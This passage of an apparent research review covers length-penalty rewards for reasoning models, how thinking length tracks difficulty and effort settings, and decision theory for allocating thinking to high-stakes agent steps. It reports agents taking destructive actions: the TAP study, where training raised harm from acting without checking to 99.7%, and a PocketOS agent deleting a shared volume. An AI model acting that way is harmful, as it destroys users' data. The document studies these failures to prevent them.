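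1 + α / length^γ.

With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, a correct answer of 300 tokens gets a reward of 1.23 and one of 600 tokens gets 1.16. The rewards for correct answers of 7,000 and 10,000 tokens differ by less than 0.01. The model therefore has a strong incentive to shorten answers that are already short, but almost none to shorten long ones.

Here the length of the answer is used as a measure of the problem's difficulty. This makes sense if long answers come from hard problems, but training also puts little pressure on a model to shorten its answers when all its attempts at an easy problem are long. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 43% fewer tokens on GSM8K, and its accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 1,629 tokens to 218 on the same test, but its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%.

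### CODA

*CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulty from the model's own success rate. It starts from the usual trade-off between accuracy and token use. On easy questions, extra tokens soon stop raising accuracy, so the best stopping point comes early. CODA turns this idea into a reward in four steps.

First, the model attempts each question 16 times. The share of correct attempts, s, measures how easy the question is, so nobody has to label the questions by difficulty.

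Second, the algorithm converts s into two weights:

- easy weight = (s − 0.75) / 0.25, or 0 if that is negative
- hard weight = (0.25 − s) / 0.25, or 0 if that is negative

If all 16 attempts are correct, the easy weight is 1. With 14 correct it is 0.5, and with 4 to 12 correct both weights are 0. With 2 correct, the hard weight is 0.5.

Third, each attempt earns

correctness × [1 + (0.2 × hard weight − 0.2 × easy weight) × relative length].

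Relative length compares an attempt's length with the others in its group on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is average. Wrong attempts always earn 0. On a question that the model always gets right, an attempt of average length earns 0.90, one a standard deviation shorter earns about 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer earns about 0.85. On a question with 2 correct attempts out of 16, a correct attempt of average length earns 1.05, and a longer one earns more.

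Fourth, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward to get each attempt's advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation.

Wu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on the same 40,000 mathematics problems that Aggarwal and Welleck had used. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with ordinary GRPO, were:

| Test | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, CODA | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, CODA |
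|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | 812 | 203 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K | 825 | 311 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| CSQA (common-sense questions) | 571 | 139 | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| MATH | 2,270 | 1,700 | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 3,399 | 2,047 | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| AMC 2023 (competition problems) | 5,022 | 4,159 | 72.2% | 72.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,077 | 8,023 | 29.6% | 29.6% |
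| AIME 2025 | 7,389 | 7,275 | 22.1% | 22.9% |
| Average | 3,546 | 2,982 | 65.5% | 65.6% |

CODA used 62% to 76% fewer tokens on the three easiest tests without reducing accuracy, but saved almost nothing on the two AIME tests. Across all eight tests it saved 16%. It saved 21% with the smaller model and 15% with the larger one, and their average accuracy was at most half a point higher. An ordinary length penalty saved more tokens on the 8-billion-parameter model but reduced its AIME 2024 accuracy to 25.4%.

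When the researchers doubled the penalty on easy questions to 0.4, the model got fewer answers right during training. When they gave the length bonus on hard questions to wrong answers as well as right ones, the model wrote much more without becoming more accurate.

The argument behind CODA assumes that harder questions gain at least as much from extra tokens as easier ones, although the algorithm can run without that assumption. The assumption seems reasonable for competition mathematics but doubtful for the bug reports that He and colleagues studied, where harder reports tended to have smaller marginal gains (a correlation of −0.78). However, those gains came from using stronger systems, not from longer thinking.

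*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) proposes a reward based more directly on the accuracy gained by thinking longer. For each question, the reward includes a bonus for length if longer reasoning is more accurate than shorter reasoning, a penalty if it is less accurate, and neither if they are equally accurate. But on a dangerous step that almost always succeeds, this comparison would rarely show a benefit from thinking longer.

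### A disaster once in 1,000 attempts

Suppose the eight rollouts from the earlier example are attempts at an easy action, such as deleting a temporary folder. Once in 1,000 attempts, the model deletes a customer's data instead. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one such error is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of groups, all eight attempts succeed, and the 200-token attempt gets a higher reward than the 1,000-token one.

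When the disaster occurs, the pass rate is 7 in 8. If the disastrous attempt used 200 tokens, its reward is 0 − 0.1 × 0.875 × 0.2, or about −0.02. A wrong sum of the same length, in a group with the same pass rate, would get the same reward.

Suppose that thinking for 1,000 tokens instead of 200 would prevent the error completely. Average correctness would rise by 0.001, while the length penalty would rise by 0.08. The added penalty is 80 times the gain in correctness, so the model learns not to do the extra thinking. The extra thinking would raise the total reward only if the disaster counted as more than 80 times as bad as a wrong sum.

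The published rewards would have much the same effect. AdaptThink's bonus of 0.05 favours skipping thinking even if that causes almost 50 more failures per 1,000 attempts. About 1.6% of CODA's groups of 16 would contain the disaster, and CODA would apply its full length penalty in the rest. These calculations also assume that the grader counts the disaster as a failure rather than checking only whether the command ran.

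A larger penalty for the disaster may not help either. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a single very bad attempt among eight gets an advantage of about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 80, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this effect in practice when they trained agents on simulated business tasks. Acting directly usually worked, but about 12% of the time there was a hidden hazard that could make it catastrophic. The agent could check first in exchange for a slightly lower reward.

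Before training, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 91.6% of the episodes with a hazard. This rose to 99.7% after ordinary GRPO, and was still 94.3% when every negative reward was multiplied by eight. Dong and colleagues explain that the many episodes in which the model succeeded without checking outweighed the occasional catastrophe. Methods such as CODA that only subtract the mean would preserve the size of a large penalty, but the model would still have to encounter the disaster during training to learn from it.

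### Do any rewards include the cost of an error?

The six main methods use correctness, some measure of length or thinking, and in most cases an estimate of difficulty.

| Method | What changes the reward for a correct answer | Reward for a wrong answer | How it estimates difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact | Distance from the requested length | 0, minus the same length charge | It doesn't |
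| SelfBudgeter | Announced budget and how closely the answer matches it | A lower range of scores, with the same budget terms | From the starting model's earlier answer |
| AdaptThink | Bonus for skipping thinking | 0, plus the same bonus | From the starting model's pass rate |
| Thinkless | Deduction for thinking | −1 | It doesn't |
| Powered length penalty | Bonus that shrinks with length | 0 | From the length of the answer |
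| CODA | Relative length, weighted by difficulty | 0 | From the pass rate within the group |

None of these training methods makes the reward for a wrong answer depend on how much harm it would do. He and colleagues similarly describe earlier work as using rewards that combine correctness with a penalty, usually for time or energy. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) adds that AdaptThink and similar methods report average accuracy and token use but don't calibrate the trade-off to a limit on risk.

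Some rewards for more specialised tasks do reflect the consequences of errors. *MedGuardBench* (2026) describes one for models that screen medical conversations for danger. It subtracts 1.0 for missing an unsafe case, 0.3 for each false flag and up to 0.1 for an answer that is too long, so missing a danger lowers the reward far more than excess length does. But the penalty for missing an unsafe case is the same however serious the case is.

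*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) uses a reward that scores the agent's final action according to the patient's true condition, then subtracts a fixed penalty for each question the agent asked. This reward can penalize one wrong decision much more than another, but it limits the number of questions, not the amount of thinking. Dong and colleagues' reward also includes harm, but it controls whether an agent checks before acting.

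*RAPO* (2026) comes closest to matching the amount of reasoning to risk. A language model rates how complex the risk in a prompt is, and the reasoning model is rewarded when the amount of its safety reasoning fits that rating. This is meant to help the model recognise and refuse harmful requests. A request to delete a temporary folder is harmless, so a method like this would probably not train the model to think longer about it, even if the model were about to delete the wrong folder.

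## How well does thinking length follow difficulty?

On average, reasoning models think longer about hard problems, which is what training that rewards brevity on easy ones should produce. But the length of a single trace is a poor guide to the problem's difficulty, because it also depends on the surrounding text, the first word of the trace and the effort level.

### Harder problems and longer traces

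*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed public records of people and models attempting the same problems. The main set, H-ARC, has 400 visual puzzles solved by filling in a grid. Five reasoning models tended to write longer traces on the puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 (1 would mean an identical ordering and 0 no relationship). DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't think before answering, showed no such tendency.

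Those correlations are weak, but other tests give much stronger ones. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) gave six kinds of reasoning problem to OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The correlation between trace length and human solving time ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the kind of problem. Across the six kinds, average trace length and average human time correlated at about 0.89.

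In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) controlled the amount of work directly by writing 40 problems in 30 versions each. Version 1 requires one operation, such as updating a matrix, and version 30 requires the same operation 30 times. For 10 of the 11 models they tested, the correlation between the number of operations and the average trace length for each version number was above 0.96.

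Averaging probably explains much of the difference between these results, since it removes most of the variation between individual problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports both average response lengths and a correlation across individual problems for 2,317 mathematics problems. The average response grew steadily from 558 tokens on problems with one equation to 839 on those with seven or more, but the correlation was only 0.22. The weaker relationship across individual problems is the relevant one for an agent, because it decides how long to think separately at each step.

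### Long traces that end in failure

Wang also compared successful and failed attempts at the same H-ARC puzzle. People's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, but the models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

In many of the failed human attempts, people seem to have given up. The typical person made only 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of these attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed traces contained more words like "wait" and "actually" than successful traces of the same length. Wang suggests that people stop when more work looks unlikely to help, while models keep generating text as if it might.

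Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models rather than repeated attempts by one model. The models also failed most of the puzzles, with failure rates ranging from about 80% for DeepSeek-R1 to 95% for QwQ-32B. A set of short intuitive-reasoning problems gave a similar result. On a set of relational-reasoning problems, however, successful traces were longer when Wang analysed the models separately from the people. Each model made at most eight errors on that set, though.

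A model may think longer because it is stuck, so a long failed trace doesn't show that thinking caused the failure. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for cases where a model had the right answer and then changed to a wrong one, by cutting traces short after each step and making the model answer immediately. Most of the models were small and worked with images as well as text. The models could often answer correctly with little or no reasoning, and stopping at the first correct answer would have raised average accuracy by nearly ten percentage points.

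No real system could stop there, because it would need to know the right answer. The method also gives a model many chances to guess the right answer. But luck probably doesn't explain all the losses, because models lost a right answer more often on open-ended questions (24% of the time) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. Simple rules for stopping early removed up to half of the redundant reasoning but didn't prevent these losses.

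More thinking isn't always useful on harder problems either. *To Think or Not to Think* compares accuracy at different trace lengths for the same question. Accuracy was high at almost any length on easy questions and low at any length on the hardest ones. Length mattered mainly on questions the model sometimes got right, where accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct attempt. To get the most correct answers from its tokens, a model should therefore think most about problems of medium difficulty and give up fairly early on hopeless ones.

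### Other influences on length

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 used 1,197 tokens on a problem that involved squaring and 817 on one that combined squaring with a sum. The combined problem requires more steps, so it should have taken more thought. But the model got the squaring problem right 38% of the time and the combined problem 50% of the time. If difficulty means the chance of failure, the squaring problem was harder, and the extra tokens matched the difficulty. The accuracy gap is small, though, and could be a difference of one attempt in eight.

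A larger test by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence. They joined 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and checked whether a model used as many tokens on each pair as on the two problems separately. On average, the models missed the expected total by 32% to 53%. AdaptThink and Thinkless, whose training was meant to fit thinking to the problem, missed it by about a third. The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on correct solutions whose lengths did add up. Its average accuracy on six tests rose from 47.6% to 52.4%, compared with 49.3% after training on correct solutions chosen without regard to length.

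Irrelevant text can also shorten thinking. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, first alone and then after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Thinking tokens, problem alone | Thinking tokens, after Shakespeare | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
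| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |

The problems were as hard as before. In the traces the researchers read, the models showed no sign of confusion and briefly dismissed the passage as irrelevant before continuing.

Most of the lost thinking was checking. With irrelevant text added to easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner, but its reasoning after that point shrank by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues also took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it.

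An earlier, unrelated question in the conversation often shortened thinking too. On difficult science questions, it cut Gemini 3 Flash Preview's thinking by 74%, but accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so most of the missing thinking had been unnecessary. In a separate test with Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, the Shakespeare passage hurt performance mostly on medium and hard problems.

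Agents build up a long history of files and tool results as they work. If the effect carries over to them, an agent would check the same deletion less carefully late in a long run than at the start. The experiments used single questions and short conversations, so this remains to be tested.

The first word of a trace also affects its length. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied three small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer than those that began with "To" or "First". The researchers then took the first 200 tokens of existing traces, changed only the first token and let the model continue. On grade-school word problems, replacing a long opener with "To" cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. Replacing a short opener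 with "Okay" increased the remaining reasoning from 48 tokens to 510.

The model picks its first word partly at random, and that word can greatly change how long it thinks about the same problem. Liu and colleagues traced much of this effect to a few later points where the model's predictions still depended heavily on the first word. Larger models may be less sensitive to the first word.

### The same tasks at every effort level

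People can also change how much a model thinks by choosing an effort level. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, describe effort as a "credence good", the economists' term for something whose buyers can't tell, even afterward, how much of it they needed. When a run succeeds, people can't tell whether a lower effort level would also have worked, so the researchers ran the same tasks at every level they tested.

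The researchers tested eight models: three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the four benchmarks pose single questions. One has 30 competition mathematics problems and the other has 198 graduate-level science questions. For the two agent benchmarks, the researchers used 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. They made several attempts at each question but ran each agent task only once per level because of the cost.

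Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 49% at low effort to 71% at xhigh. To measure waste, the researchers looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every effort level. On these tasks, going from low to xhigh multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost by 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and by 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. In the most extreme case across all models and benchmarks, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

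Longer thinking accounts for only part of the increase in cost. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average run grew from about 15 model calls to 28, and each call reprocessed the whole history. Part of this growth came from extra checking. Turning reasoning off could also raise costs. On tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

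Sun and colleagues conclude that effort acts more like a multiplier on computation than a ceiling. A ceiling would not affect easy tasks, which would finish well below it. Hu and Wang had concluded the opposite five months earlier. The gpt-oss models they tested used almost exactly the same number of tokens on simple arithmetic at low, medium and high effort, and the differences on other tasks were modest.

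The two studies have no models in common, so differences in training may explain why they disagree. The tasks also differ. A model has little left to do after adding two two-digit numbers, but an agent that has fixed a bug can always run another test.

Thinking length can still follow difficulty when the effort setting acts as a multiplier. If high effort triples the tokens on every task, hard tasks still get more than easy ones. But a developer who raises the effort level to guard against a mistake in one dangerous step also pays for extra tokens on all the harmless ones.

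Anthropic wrote in July that higher effort "generally won't artificially inflate usage for simple tasks", and that it watches for overthinking during training. Results for its own models fit this poorly. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at every level, xhigh effort cost three times as much as low effort. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a smaller test of Claude Opus 5 on two software tasks at five effort levels. The scores were the same at every level, but the cost rose with each increase in effort on one task and went up and down on the other.

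Anthropic could reply that these tasks are not simple and that users who select high effort are asking for the extra checks. Sun and colleagues' method can't rule this out. If a model solves a task 90% of the time at every effort level, it still has a 59% chance of passing one run at each of five levels, and the task would then count as always solved. Extra effort could cut the failure rate on such a task from 10% to 1%, and the change would barely show in single runs. That improvement might be well worth three times the cost when failure destroys data, though it may not be when failure does little harm.

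Models also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. This is weak evidence that extra thinking does harm, because two runs at the same level would also solve slightly different sets of tasks. On DeepSWE, another benchmark, which has four runs per task at each level, models still failed some tasks at higher levels that they had solved at lower ones, but about as often as chance would predict.

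### Choosing the level in advance

Sun and colleagues also had models read a task description and choose the lowest effort level they expected to be enough. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones.

The models had to choose before opening a file or running a command, so an agent that adjusts its thinking during a run might do better. But it may not predict its token use well either. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examines eight models on real bug reports. People's difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the number of tokens the agents used, and the agents' own predictions correlated weakly to moderately with their actual use.

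A simple alternative worked better. The agent starts at the lowest level and restarts at the highest if an outside check finds that it has failed. For every model and benchmark, this succeeded at least as often as always using the highest level. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut costs by 17%.

Some of that gain comes from having a second attempt. On DeepSWE, Sol succeeded 60% of the time with up to two low-effort attempts ($1.69 per task), 77% with a low-effort attempt followed by one at xhigh ($3.80), and 80% with up to two at xhigh ($6.04). So raising the effort on the second attempt also helps, and the mixed approach gets most of the benefit of two xhigh attempts for much less money.

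The method needs a reliable check and the ability to start again after each failure. An agent that has permanently deleted the wrong database, for example, can't start again.

### Several problems and one budget

In the tests so far, thinking more about one problem did not limit how much a model could think about another. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models contests of six problems with one shared budget, which was either 20% or 80% of what the model normally used on such a contest. The budget was counted in tokens for models without tools and in actions for agents. The problems came from mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, and each was worth one point.

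The researchers also ran each problem alone at several budget levels, five times each, and calculated which division of the shared budget would have produced the most correct answers. With 80% of its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 3.94 of the six mathematics problems on average, while the best division would have solved 5.08. Across 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and tool use, the best division beat the model's own in 71 and tied with it in the remaining one.

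That comparison is demanding because it uses results that were unavailable in advance, some of which were lucky. A simpler comparison divides the budget equally among the problems. Without tools and with the 80% budget, an equal division would have beaten the choices of at least three of the six models. This comparison is also somewhat generous to the alternative, since it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within that problem's share.

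The clearest evidence of poor allocation is that every model without tools did worse on the last problem than on the first, with both budgets. The problems were in random order, so the last was no harder on average than the first. With the 20% budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the tokens that the researchers could assign to a problem, compared with an equal share of 17%.

Agents could see how much budget remained and change their plans, but they often didn't. Four of the six models substantially changed strategy in 39% to 63% of their runs, and GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 never did. With the smaller budget, most models missed solvable problems mainly because they had spent too much on others. With the larger budget, the most common mistake was to abandon a problem partway through that the model had solved when given only that problem.

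Wang and colleagues then required three of the models to try every problem briefly before returning to any of them. All three did better at programming, with GLM-5.2 rising from 2.02 correct answers to 2.92. Results in the other subjects were mixed, and Hy-3's score in abstract reasoning fell from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers think this is because compiling and testing a program shows which problems need more work, while a quick attempt at a mathematics or abstract-reasoning problem uses up budget without revealing much.

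## How much thinking does a high-stakes step deserve?

Every problem in the R³-Bench contests was worth one point, so the best way to divide the budget was to put tokens where they would add the most correct answers. But when an agent works through a task, a mistake can do more harm at some steps than at others. Decision theorists can account for this difference by treating thinking as an action that uses resources and valuing it by how much it improves the decision that follows.

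### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). *Selecting Computations* (2012) traces the idea to Matheson, who in 1968 borrowed it from Howard's work on what information is worth to a decision-maker.

An agent with beliefs b would choose the action a with the highest expected utility U, a measure of how good the outcome is. A computation c changes its beliefs to b′, and these may favour a different action. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) defines the value of the computation in these terms:

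VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c),

where each max is taken over the available actions and E averages over the beliefs that the computation might produce. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and acts once no computation has a positive value. Thinking therefore pays only if it might change the action. An agent that will delete a table whatever it concludes gains nothing by thinking about it first.

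Suppose a coding agent faces a hard bug fix and an easy deletion. Extra thinking would cut the bug fix's chance of error from 40% to 30%, and each failure costs $20. The same amount of thinking would cut the deletion's chance of error from 1% to 0.5%, and a wrong deletion costs $50,000. Before subtracting the price of the tokens, the thinking is worth:

- Bug fix: (0.40 − 0.30) × $20 = $2
- Deletion: (0.01 − 0.005) × $50,000 = $250

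If the tokens cost ten cents, the agent should think longer about both the deletion and the bug fix. If it can afford to think longer about only one, that should be the deletion, even though the bug fix is 40 times as likely to fail and longer thinking would raise the fix's success rate 20 times as much. This holds as long as a wrong deletion costs more than $400.

### How the amount grows with the stakes

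Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same reasoning to the human mind. In their account, the best mental strategy for a decision is the one that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)],

where u is the utility of the result, t is the time the strategy takes, ρ is the mental resources it ties up, and λ is what those resources would be worth elsewhere. They describe an analysis by Vul and colleagues of how many mental simulations a person should run before choosing between two options. The best number is usually very small, and one is enough when acting takes at most three times as long as simulating. It rises when the stakes rise relative to the value of the person's time.

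It need not rise in proportion. Suppose that every 1,000 thinking tokens cost one cent and halve the chance of error. For the deletion, the first 1,000 tokens are worth $250, the next 1,000 are worth $125, and so on. The fifteenth thousand is worth 1.5 cents and the sixteenth is worth less than a cent, so the agent should stop at 15,000. The same calculation gives these budgets:

| Initial chance of error | Cost of failure | Tokens worth using |
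|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 | 4,000 |
| 40% | $20 | 9,000 |
| 1% | $50,000 | 15,000 |
| 40% | $50,000 | 20,000 |

Multiplying the stakes by 2,500 adds only 11,000 tokens, because each doubling of the stakes makes it worth halving the chance of error about once more. Doubling the initial chance of error has the same effect as doubling the stakes. If the agent ignored the stakes and gave the dangerous deletion 4,000 tokens, it would save 11 cents but add about $31 in expected damage.

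Steady halving is a generous assumption, because a model's accuracy often stops improving long before 15,000 tokens. Once it stops improving, more thinking isn't justified, however high the stakes.

### One budget for many steps

He and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed budget. Each task x has a weight w_x, which represents the cost of failure, and the aim is to minimise the total of

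w_x × (1 − probability of success).

Each task gets either a low or a high level of computation. Moving a task to the high level raises its chance of success by Δ_x, its marginal gain, and so lowers the total expected loss by w_x × Δ_x, where w_x is the task's stakes. Every upgrade uses the same amount of extra computation, so the budget fixes how many tasks can get one. The best plan upgrades the tasks with the largest positive values of w_x × Δ_x.

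Suppose a plan upgrades the $2 bug fix but not the $250 deletion. Swapping them uses no more of the budget and lowers the expected loss by $248. A similar swap improves any plan that departs from the ranking. If upgrades use different amounts of the budget, ranking them by each product divided by the amount used gives a good approximation, though the chosen upgrades may not use the whole budget.

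Routing by difficulty gives the upgrades to the tasks most likely to fail. Barring coincidence, this matches the best plan only when the stakes are equal, so that w_x doesn't affect the ranking, and harder tasks gain more from extra computation.

On the bug reports that He and colleagues studied, neither condition holds. Harder reports gained less from extra computation, even when the researchers left out the 76 that no system had solved (a correlation of −0.49). Stakes were almost unrelated to marginal gain (+0.09), so knowing that a task is high-stakes doesn't show where extra computation will help either. If no amount of computation can solve a dangerous task, its marginal gain is zero, and so is the product of its stakes and marginal gain.

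On a set of mathematics problems, difficulty did track marginal gain (+0.26), and routing by difficulty worked better than routing by stakes. The researchers then increased the assumed gap between the worst and mildest errors, and routing by stakes worked better once the worst error was about 30 times as bad as the mildest.

Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, gives a formula for marginal gain when the extra computation consists of repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and a model has already made m attempts, one more raises the chance that at least one is right by

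p(1 − p)^m.

A second attempt adds 25 percentage points to the chance of solving a question with p = 0.5, but only about one point when p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. The gain is largest at medium difficulty. Nguyen's method weights every question equally, but multiplying the formula by the harm a failure would cause would give a version of the stakes-times-gain rule.

### Estimating the gain

Marginal gain is hard to predict. When He and colleagues asked two language models to forecast it from the bug reports, the forecasts were almost unrelated to the actual gains, with correlations between −0.07 and +0.05. After a failed first attempt, an automated check of that attempt weakly predicted whether more attempts would succeed (+0.23). The researchers' practical scheduler therefore ranks tasks by predicted stakes alone. This is reasonable where stakes vary much more than gains do, as in the example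 of the bug fix and the deletion.

Rare errors are especially hard to measure. A standard statistical test would need about 4,700 runs each with short and long thinking to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%. A company may be able to estimate that losing its database would cost $50,000 without knowing whether more thinking makes that loss less likely. But it doesn't need a precise figure, because at those stakes, reducing the chance of the loss by just 0.004 percentage points is worth as much as the whole improvement to the bug fix.

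The gain from thinking can also be negative, because a language model may abandon a right answer. In the theory, a rational agent can always keep its first choice, so thinking can't make its expected decision worse, leaving aside the time and compute it takes. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3-14B draft solutions with the right answer but the wrong supporting numbers, on questions it could solve from scratch. The model lost 61 of 63 right answers when told to extract the numbers again from the question, compared with 7 when told simply to check the calculation.

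Those drafts were deliberately misleading, so the figures don't show how often extra review does harm in ordinary use. But high stakes magnify any harm from extra thinking as well as any benefit. If extra thinking raised the deletion's chance of error from 1% to 1.2%, it would add $100 in expected damage.

### Looking, undoing and acting in time

Thinking is only one way to reduce expected harm. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) weighs benefits against drawbacks in the same way for reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking outcomes, all of which make an agent take longer.

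Gathering evidence is better than thinking longer when the error comes from a missing fact. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) separates the value of outside information from that of information an agent produces by thinking. Suppose the deletion's 1% chance of error comes entirely from not knowing whether an address belongs to the live database. If nothing the agent has read settles the question, thinking leaves the chance at 1% and is worth nothing. Looking up the address would remove the error and is worth up to $500. If the agent has to ask a developer instead, and the interruption costs $10, the expected saving is still $490.

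The agent may still need to do some thinking, because it has to notice that it is missing a fact and work out where to find it. In the PocketOS case, brief thought might have been enough for the agent to ask what else used the volume, but it could not have answered that question by thinking longer without a lookup.

If an action can be undone, checking afterwards may save more than extra thinking beforehand. Suppose the hosting company keeps deleted data for 48 hours, restoring it costs $200, and a routine check catches 95% of wrong deletions in time. The expected loss then falls from $500 to about $27, plus the cost of the check. Extra thinking that halves the chance of error would, on its own, only reduce the loss to $250. With the undo period and the check in place, the same thinking is worth about $13 instead of $250.

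Undoing a step works only for mistakes that somebody notices. A faulty migration can corrupt records without any visible failure, and the undo period may expire before anyone finds out. Thinking beforehand is worth more when a mistake could go unnoticed.

Delay can also be harmful, because the world can change while an agent thinks. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the example of deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. The planner's loss includes the cost of the evacuations and the expected harm from leaving people in cities that suffer major damage. The high stakes call for careful thought, but also for finishing before the tornado arrives. If the deletion would stop a data leak that costs $1,000 a minute, 30 seconds of thinking costs $500, twice what the thinking is worth.

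### Deciding when to stop

To apply the theory exactly, an agent would have to calculate the value of each further thought, and that calculation is itself thinking. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this "Hamlet's problem": choosing the best moment to stop reasoning requires reasoning about reasoning (metareasoning), which needs its own stopping point, and so on. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that the resources an agent uses for this are no longer available for the problem itself. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, in many settings an agent that reasons well would do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it would use more computation to reach the same answer. A modest amount of metareasoning can be better than either.

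One shortcut is to value each step of thinking as if it were the last. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions, but the researchers also showed that the shortcut's assumption is false in general.

The shortcut fails when two thoughts are useful only together. An agent might need to work out both that a token has access to production and that its delete command names a shared volume. If neither conclusion alone would change its decision, the shortcut gives the first one no value, and the agent deletes the volume without reaching the second.

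Lieder and Griffiths avoid the regress by arguing that evolution, development and experience have already given people simple rules that work well enough, so people don't solve this problem afresh for each decision. Reasoning models likewise get many of their habits about when to stop thinking from training, where the penalty for an error is usually the same for every task.

### How people respond to higher stakes

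People adjust to stakes in some experiments. Lieder and Griffiths cite studies in which people chose repeatedly between two options that paid out at random. With small payments, people tended to pick each option about as often as it paid out. As payments rose, they moved towards always choosing the better one. The theory predicts this shift if people run more mental simulations before each choice.

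Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested much higher stakes with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. They randomly assigned sessions to a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the students' median monthly income. Every student also answered questions on a different kind of task with no bonus.

People often get these tasks wrong. Each puzzle in the Cognitive Reflection Test has a tempting but incorrect answer. One base-rate question is how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer. In the Wason task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. The researchers used both an abstract and a more intuitive version of the base-rate and Wason tasks.

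| Task | Average time, $1.30 bonus | Average time, $130 bonus | Correct, $1.30 bonus | Change with $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 seconds | 213 seconds | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 seconds | 445 seconds | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Base rates, intuitive | 369 seconds | 560 seconds | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Wason, abstract | 175 seconds | 227 seconds | 19% | −4.8 points |
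| Wason, intuitive | 106 seconds | 135 seconds | 59% | +2.8 points |

Response times rose by 39% overall, but the only statistically significant improvement in performance was on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The 68 economists and Harvard students asked to predict the results had, on average, expected the higher bonus to improve performance by about 25%.

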